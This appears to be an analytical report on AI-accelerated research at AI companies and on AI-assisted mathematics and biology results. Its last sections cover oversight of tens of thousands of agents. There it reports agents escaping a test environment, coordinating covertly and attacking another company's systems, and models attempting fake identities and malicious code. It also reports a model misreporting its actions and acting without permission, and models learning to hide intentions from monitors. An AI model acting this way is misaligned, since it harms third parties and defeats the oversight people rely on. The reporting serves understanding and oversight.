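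Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

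Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. Scientists may be strict with a rival answer to their own question, but they are also best placed to notice what it misses. Still, agents did extremely well when a rubric defined success, as in Anthropic's 97% result, and much worse when they had to convince experienced researchers. Most scientific questions are closer to the second case.

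### How much faster the company moves

The simplest way to measure the speedup is to ask the people who use the tools. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition should exclude jobs like the 800 repairs. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

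Staff estimates have risen steeply since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October employees estimated they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered such answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because a more productive employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

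Counting code doesn't rely on opinions, but it has other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used standard economic models to estimate what the increase implies for research, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In all of his models, coding agents more than double a researcher's total output.

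Kwa's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption about the quality of the code. An agent can write a long program where an engineer would have written a short one, and if half of the new code is padding, the eightfold rise falls to fourfold. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

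All of these figures measure individuals. Anthropic's safety policy depends instead on whether AI has doubled the company's overall pace of progress, and in its August Risk Report Anthropic concluded that it had not. Later estimates are closer to a doubling. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the technical report accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The report for Haiku 5.5 estimated it at about 1.7 times. In November, METR published an estimate of 1.9 times.

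METR's estimate is the only one from outside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full time at the company from mid-August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

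The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that the pace after that date was 1.9 times the old one, so a score that used to rise 10 points a year would now rise 19. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

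Different ways of analysing the data give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR also notes that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also includes unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has barely changed.

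METR was confident that computing power had not grown faster than before. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of this number. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. The rest would come from other causes, which METR thinks played a large part in late 2025. A rise to 1.7 would fit Anthropic's view that AI alone had not yet doubled the pace, but METR's estimates are far too uncertain to exclude a doubling.

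METR and Anthropic may still disagree about the threshold. METR reviewed the public and private versions of the August Risk Report, and ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's test requires only that automation plausibly explain much of a doubling, so an estimate of 1.9 with wide error bars is consistent with either answer. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, promised a separate report on where the company stands.

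Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would help rivals go faster, which would make the risks worse.

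Even with these weaknesses, METR's assessment gives the first outside estimate of the human-directed speedup at a leading laboratory. Anthropic staff told METR that AI accelerates their research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. So the company roughly doubled its pace while people still made the choices and judgments. The example in Anthropic's policy assumes that computing power and better algorithms contribute equally to progress. On that assumption, an overall pace 1.9 times the earlier one means that algorithms improved about 2.8 times as fast as before, because the growth of computing power had not sped up.

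The gap between 12 and 1.9 has several possible explanations. If AI makes about half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.9. Experiments also wait for chips, so a researcher who produces far more ideas may be able to test only some of them. People may also overestimate their own gains. The 12-fold figure therefore doesn't show that people are holding back a company that could otherwise move 12 times as fast.

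### The comparison nobody has published

To measure the autonomous speedup, a laboratory would have to give two groups of agents the same problems and the same number of chips. People would choose the experiments and judge the results for one group, while AI would do both for the other. The laboratory would then compare how long each group took to produce findings that held up when others tried to use them. No laboratory has published such a comparison, so none has shown what it would gain by removing the last human decisions.

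The project on weak supervisors comes closest to measuring how much human direction slows research, but it compared two researchers with agents working alone and had no group in which researchers directed the agents. The agents alone closed 97% of the gap. If researchers and agents together had closed as much in the same time, the project would have shown that human direction does not slow work on a problem of this kind. If they had needed twice as long, it would have shown a substantial delay. Without that group, the agents' result is compatible with either outcome.

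Forecasters sometimes fill this gap by extending a trend. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's index and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Some data support the mid-2027 forecast, although the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over, but there is much less support for nearly full automation. People still supervise and approve work at AL4, so they could make every final decision even if the index reached 100%. Full automation means AL5, and Anthropic had recorded none by August, so there is no trend to extend.

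There are early indications that the zeros won't last. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, and METR expects such contributions to play a larger role soon. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of chips, data or new ideas would slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Forecasters have also been too cautious recently. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, for example.

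A company could run the missing comparison on a small scale without letting AI direct its main research programme. Anthropic already has a suitable problem and scoring method, and adding a group of agents directed by researchers would cost roughly another $18,000 in computing, plus the researchers' time. It could also repeat the experiment without the rubric and have experienced researchers judge the findings, as the original authors did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. This would cost more and take longer, but it would measure how much time human judgement adds on questions where nobody can write the scoring rules in advance.

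## Who directed recent AI-assisted results in mathematics and biology

The companies' promises cover science in general, and in 2026 they published a series of results in mathematics and biology. People chose the question behind each of the best-known results, but how much else they decided varied widely. In one system, a mathematician approves every goal before the agents start, while Anthropic's biologists gave 950 agents a broad instruction and let them decide which leads to follow.

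### Google's workbench for mathematicians

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind built to work alongside a mathematician. Its example is a variant of the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor. In the variant, the shape must get around both left-hand and right-hand corners. The mathematician uploads a recent paper and asks for a proof that no such shape can exceed a certain size.

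Before work on the proof begins, a coordinating agent asks the mathematician which open variant they care about, and whether any new limit would do or only the exact one. It then drafts a research question and a list of goals. Other agents start only after the mathematician has edited the wording and approved both. They search the literature, design a computer search that would give a rigorous limit, write the code and run it on many machines. The mathematician can redirect the work at any point. Agents that get stuck ask for help, and the system keeps a record of failed approaches and marks doubtful steps in the margins of a draft paper.

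The mathematician fully directs the work and spends little time waiting, because the agents keep working while the mathematician reads and thinks. Google reports that the system helped early users solve open problems and find references they had overlooked. It also reports a score of 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best of the systems it compared in May. The score measures how well the agents solve problems that somebody else has posed, but not how much sooner a mathematician finishes a project with the agents' help. The proofs are informal and no software verifies each step, so the mathematician still has to check them.

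### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September OpenAI worked on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, using far more agents and far less conversation. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers $1 million for the answer. Its official statement of the problem has four versions, two requiring a proof that the flow always stays smooth and two requiring a proof that it can break down.

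OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to separate what the staff decided from what the agents did:

1. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of Clay's prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others.
2. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents, so that some tried to prove smoothness and others breakdown.
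3. Nearly 100 agents settled an easier question, about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and showed them the easier solution.
4. Staff switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on, and the group that found the proof had received this guidance.

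About 10,000 agents proved that the flow can break down, finishing 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model took 17 more hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check that each step follows from the previous ones. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

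The agents found the mathematics, but people decided several times where to put the effort and had already supplied the method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to build a breakdown from an infinite series of well-behaved layers. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize, and the remaining step was to smooth it. The 88 hours therefore cover the last stretch of work that Martínez-Zoroa began in a 2021 dissertation.

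Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also worked on related problems with Claude and Codex for almost a year. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, and a week later they had a Lean-verified proof for frictionless fluids under an outside force.

A year under human direction and four days without it can't be compared fairly, because OpenAI had a stronger model, thousands of agents and a hint that the problem was close to being solved. Buckmaster also suspects that OpenAI's system benefited from drafts the pair had kept in Codex. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before it was released. The company first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models, but later said an internal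 investigation had excluded any influence.

The rumour is relevant to who chooses problems, because OpenAI's staff didn't need an AI that could pick good ones. Mathematicians elsewhere had already shown, by working on this problem, that it was worth a large effort. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that researchers will now stop sharing promising directions, since even a rumour can trigger a massive AI effort on the same problem. Companies would then lose some of the human judgement they have been getting for free.

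### Checking proofs that nobody has read

With Lean, people only have to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the problem mathematicians asked about, which can be quick. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are spread along the number line, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its shared library certified both the statement and the proof, although nobody had read the whole argument.

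OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces of physics, took longer to check. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, having checked that the Lean code matched the problem. They don't claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not published.

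Understanding the Navier–Stokes proof is taking much longer than finding it. Several mathematicians told NPR that the 166-page paper is almost unreadable, and James Maynard of Oxford said it was very hard to extract any human understanding from it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code and the paper don't correspond, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, which would mean that software has checked a different proof from the one people have been trying to read.

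The Clay institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would not rush its review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since claimed the harder result, a breakdown with no outside force, but others can't fully check it until the two release a missing file of numerical data.

The speedup depends heavily on what counts as finishing. OpenAI took 105 hours to produce a valid Lean proof, but eleven weeks after the announcement, mathematicians still did not understand the idea well enough to use it elsewhere.

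The Riemann work also shows that directing an AI closely doesn't guarantee that the director can follow the result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge, a mathematician, chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge concedes that he is not yet expert in those parts.

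### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from one procedure that used, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This suggests that a single fixed procedure can produce many results with almost no human direction. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability.

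People therefore did little while the model worked. They picked the 4,000 problems beforehand and afterward judged which answers were worth publishing. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI did not release its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the problem statements contained. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, about one for every eleven problems posed.

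Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but OpenAI says some of the unchecked ones could contain errors. An advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI decide how to release the work but did not endorse the results. One mathematician checking one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to check all 722. Software companies have a similar review backlog, but far more qualified reviewers.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

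Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first finding from a biology laboratory the company set up in the spring. Anthropic says Claude needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka Claude, DNA'yı değiştiren yeni enzim sisteminin keşfine katkı sağladı*, researchers told about 950 Claude agents to search a large DNA database for "new and interesting" reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours the agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for a closer look. Anthropic estimates that this work would take an expert weeks or months.

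One agent noticed a string of short repeats next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. One gene is for a known enzyme and the other is for a mystery protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. People then ran all the laboratory experiments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* says the experiments suggest that the system could be programmable, as CRISPR is. Nobody knows yet what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the preprint.

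The researchers chose the family of enzymes, and the agents decided what counted as interesting within it. That is a larger research decision than the agents in Google's workbench make without asking. But people set up the search and then chose to spend laboratory time on what it found.

NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a system. A Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

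A biologist at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* names him as Mestre and says that his team had studied the enzyme system for four years, used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three, and not yet published. He asks whether Claude reached the finding by its own reasoning or with some guidance from his team's results, but he doesn't say that it copied the work.

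Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists have no access to records of that input. Outsiders can't check the last two statements. If Anthropic is right, the agents found in 21 hours something that specialists had spent years on, though the specialists may have learned far more about it than the agents did. If Mestre's worry is justified, people did part of the work that Anthropic credits to Claude, and the 21 hours would be weak evidence of how fast agents can find something that no user has described to them.

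### Agents' designs in the laboratory

*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, a peer-reviewed paper published in *Nature* in 2025, describes how Swanson, Wu and colleagues asked a team of AI agents to design molecules that would bind to recent variants of the coronavirus. One agent played the principal investigator, and others played specialists and a critic. The agents chose to modify four known nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies, and chose the software for doing so. People then made and tested 92 of the designs. More than 90% yielded usable, soluble protein, and two bound recent variants better than the originals did while still binding the older virus.

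Binding in a test tube is only an early step toward a treatment, but the researchers report results for the whole batch, and the tests did not rely on an AI's assessment. People chose the target and kept control of the evidence, and the agents made the choices in between.

In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets with very little human involvement after the initial prompt. Over 20% of the designs succeeded, with rates for individual targets ranging from 0% to 90%. Anthropic expects that expert protein designers who guided Claude and commented on intermediate results would do even better, but it didn't test this. If it is right, better results would make up for some of the time that human direction takes.

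### AlphaFold

The best-known scientific gain from AI came from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has no goals to pursue. It takes a protein's sequence of building blocks and predicts the shape the protein folds into. It doesn't select the protein, plan an experiment or decide what the shape means. Its creators Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and a public database contains more than 200 million of its predictions.

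Before AlphaFold, determining one protein's structure by experiment could take months or years. The effect on research as a whole is smaller than that saving suggests. According to an Innovation Growth Lab analysis that Google DeepMind publicised in 2025, scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. Early adopters may be more productive anyway, so AlphaFold may not account for all of that difference. Amdahl's law predicts such a gap when only one step of a process gets faster.

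Companies selling agents present them as a different kind of help from narrow tools like AlphaFold. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Anthropic's Jonah Cool calls AlphaFold's achievement incredible but says his company aims instead to put AI into the daily work of research teams. The agents would take over slow analysis and coordination while people make the discoveries. An agent can speed up many steps where AlphaFold speeds up one, so its possible gain is larger, even with people in charge. But it also makes many more choices that somebody has to check, which is one reason to rely on narrow tools.

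### The cases compared

| Case | Who chose the question | Who did the work | Who checked it | Time | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-mathematician | The mathematician, who approves each goal | Agents, with the mathematician steering | AI reviewers, then the mathematician | Depends on the project | Google's own account of early tests |
| OpenAI: Navier–Stokes | OpenAI staff, from Clay's list, after a rumour | About 10,000 agents, which staff regrouped and re-prompted | Lean, then mathematicians | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | Experts think it correct; Clay has yet to finish its review |
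| OpenAI: 722 manuscripts | OpenAI staff, who posed about 4,000 problems | An unreleased model | Lean for many results, nobody yet for others | Computing worth about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Little so far |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, who also chose the approach | Alpöge and Claude | Lean | Unstated | Two Lean organisations certified it |
| Anthropic: enzyme system | Researchers chose the enzyme family; agents chose the lead | 950 agents searched; people ran the experiments | Anthropic's scientists | 21 hours for the search | No peer review; a Copenhagen team claims earlier work |
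| Virtual Lab: nanobodies | Researchers | Agents designed; people ran the experiments | Researchers, by laboratory test | No comparison with people | Peer review |
| AlphaFold | The scientist who uses it | AlphaFold predicts; people do the rest | Experiments | Minutes or hours per protein | Extensive |

None of these results needed AI to choose its own question. Mathematicians have published lists of open problems for more than a century, and picking one takes almost no time. Letting an agent choose would have saved OpenAI perhaps an hour out of 105. Biology has fewer ready-made questions, so choosing well matters more there, but Anthropic's researchers still needed only to name a family of enzymes.

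The agents' earlier choices saved more time than their final selection. No person could have looked at 200,000 genes in 21 hours, but a scientist could have reviewed the final 20 in a day or two and approved the ones to pursue. That would have delayed the project slightly and let people decide how to commit the laboratory's time. Amodei's virtual biologist would do much more than these agents, because it would also design the experiments and interpret them.

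Judging is where human direction becomes slow. Lean lets mathematicians accept a result before they understand it, but medicine has no equivalent.

These cases show that AI can greatly speed up research that people direct when the problem has a clear question and a good test. They don't show how much AI would speed up research that it directed itself, because nobody has published the results of letting an agent find its own problem. An AI might choose questions that people would never think to ask, but results on problems that people chose can't show whether it would.

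The record also consists of successes. On 1 August OpenAI published what its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls "a selection of ten results", each produced with under $2,000 of computing. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 100 problems, each success would have cost up to $20,000. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results drew on ideas in the recent literature without properly citing them, so people had contributed more than the announcement suggested.

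OpenAI did better in October, when it reported the number of problems posed as well as the number of manuscripts. Biology companies could do the same by reporting how many searches they ran before finding an enzyme worth announcing. Anthropic's protein work comes closest, since it includes the targets for which no design succeeded.

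## Human oversight when thousands of agents work at once

People chose the problem that OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved in 88 hours, but nobody could have followed what each agent was doing. The laboratories now face the same difficulty in their everyday work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. Anthropic published this figure in September with an account of how it monitors the agents, and Raj reported both.

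### What people see of Anthropic's 30,000 agents

An automated monitor checks every action an agent on the platform is about to take, usually within seconds, and can block it. A second system examines the records afterwards. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Each week the monitoring also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts, or records of what an agent did, for further review. People receive the 50 or so with the highest priority.

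People therefore see only the flagged transcripts, about one in 2,000. At ten minutes each, 50 transcripts take one person about a day. Reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 people working full time. Approving a billion decisions in advance, at five seconds each, would take about 8,700 people a month, and the agents would have to wait for approval.

An engineer who works with one coding agent can approve each command before it runs. On Anthropic's platform, software approves the commands, and people investigate a small selection of the cases it flags as suspicious. Their job has changed from approving the work to auditing an automated checker, so they need to know how often the checker is wrong.

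The published figures don't show how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. A low block rate could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most misbehaviour. The 50 escalated transcripts can reveal false alarms but not misses, because the monitoring flagged all of them. To find misses, people would have to read transcripts that the system had passed. If they read 50 of these a week, chosen at random, and found nothing wrong for a year, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 870 was bad. With 30,000 agents, that could still be a large number of bad transcripts. Planting known violations and counting how many the monitor catches would be more informative, at least for the kinds of violation that people can think of.

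These figures leave out some human contact with the agents. Staff still assign the agents' work, read the results and decide what to do next, even on the 26% of the work that Claude led. But staff mostly see what an agent reports, and where agents work three times as many hours as people, as they do at OpenAI, nobody watches most of the agents' individual actions.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

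The main case of 2026 began with a test of cybersecurity skills at OpenAI. Agents left the environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI later reported that it had found out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

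OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had been monitoring some of its agents. It had concentrated on models that staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. After testing its safeguards retrospectively, OpenAI said it believed that those it used for its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate monitors but had not applied them to these agents.

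Other incidents were less serious but suggest that the problem was not confined to one company. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar escapes in internal tests. It adds that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into a public software project. Fortune reported in September that another swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had failed to disclose the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its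 agents.

The companies responded with a series of pauses, most of them short.

| Company and cause | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions | Staff access to the model | Until OpenAI had added monitoring and user controls, then limited access |
| OpenAI: the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
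| OpenAI: the attack, and signs that Astra had critical cyber abilities | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: a research model gained limited internet access in September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its task | Public release | Cancelled |
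| Anthropic: concerns about security and alignment | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the first pause in the table concerned a model that a limited number of staff were already using. The company's existing tests had missed the failures, and it turned those failures into new tests before restoring access.

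Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite position from OpenAI. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its August Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced the pauses shown in the table, which covered some tests and training environments but not the models themselves.

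The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of case, because the model had not escaped from anything. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. These faults make it harder for people to direct the model in ordinary use. A scientist can't judge a result properly if the agent misreports which experiments it ran.

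### What OpenAI's restrictions cost

OpenAI restricted its own research twice within three weeks and published data on what happened to its computing power. Although OpenAI did not design the restrictions as an experiment, the data are some of the best evidence available on what developers give up for oversight. They cover only reinforcement learning.

OpenAI began with a broad restriction on 20 July, when it shut down the service that let models run code during training. It then restored the service with much tighter limits. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new limits, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

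The second restriction came on 7 August, when OpenAI required all work on Astra to move to more secure environments because of the model's possible cyber abilities. Over the following week, according to OpenAI, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the total. Out of every 100 units of computing power before the restriction, the allocation changed roughly as follows:

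| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

OpenAI lost only about 2% of its activity by this measure. The paper concludes that computing power is valuable and flexible, so a company that restricts one use of it will find another. It also reports that researchers described looking for other uses for the chips.

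Computing power is an imperfect measure of research, however. Researchers presumably preferred to work on Astra, since they moved away only when they had to. If an hour of computing on Astra was worth the same as an hour on another model, the restriction reduced research by 2%. If it was worth twice as much, the reduction was about 14%, and if five times as much, about 31%. OpenAI's data show that the chips stayed busy, but researchers could still have lost a good deal of progress on the strongest model.

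Between 20 July and 6 August, runs that tested the new security measures used most of the Astra-class computing, so some of the later fall could also reflect the end of those tests. A single week is too short to show whether teams returned to Astra after moving their work into the secure environments.

Still, total research computing fell when OpenAI limited what any model could do during training, but the computing moved elsewhere when it limited only one class of models. A safeguard that applies to a single dangerous model can reduce the danger from that model with little disruption to the company's other work. It would therefore do little to bring about the overall slowdown in AI progress that Amodei wants when he calls for "pacing".

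The effect on safety also depends on what the computing power is used for. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, thezvi reports. The 17.2% rise could include some of that work as well as research on making other models more capable. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research, or 12% counting only AI-driven research. Raj notes Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing power.

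Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI puts at about 20% of what the monitored agents use. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer could therefore run about 83% as many agents. If having fewer agents reduced AI's speed in the computing project described earlier from 50 times human speed to 42 times, the project would take 12.1 weeks instead of 11.8 with people making the decisions, and 2.4 weeks instead of 2 with AI making them. Monitoring slows research by a larger percentage when AI directs it, because people's decisions no longer take up most of the time. In both cases, monitoring adds much less time than waiting for people to approve each step.

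### Whether monitors can still read a model's reasoning

Many monitors depend on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out in ordinary language as it works. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often stated in this text that they intended to cheat on a task, and that a second model could read it and flag the misbehaviour. OpenAI thought such monitoring might be one of the few tools for overseeing superhuman models. But the company also found that penalising models for their "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught them to hide their intentions. Training models too hard to satisfy the monitor can therefore make the monitor useless.

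A year later the evidence was still fairly reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models to control how they wrote their reasoning, such as by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this only 0.3% of the time in long passages of reasoning. Most of the 13 or more models tested managed it less than 10% of the time, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36%. The rate rose by up to four percentage points when the models knew somebody was monitoring them.

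The tests measured whether a model can disguise its reasoning when told to. A model could also leave out an important step without trying to disguise anything. In November, OpenAI defined monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. By that definition, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it.

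In September OpenAI warned, without giving any measurement, that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that nobody can assume safety work will keep pace. The company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release. Monitorability would also be the first check under the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass.

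OpenAI has also made its monitoring less dependent on models' written reasoning. The system it introduced in August starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every word or word fragment it produces. AI investigators then review suspicious cases, looking at the agent's actions, the whole sequence of events, and any available reasoning. If a model stopped writing down its plans, the investigators might still notice when it acted on them, but for some actions, such as an attack on another company, that could be too late.

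### Safety cases before training continues

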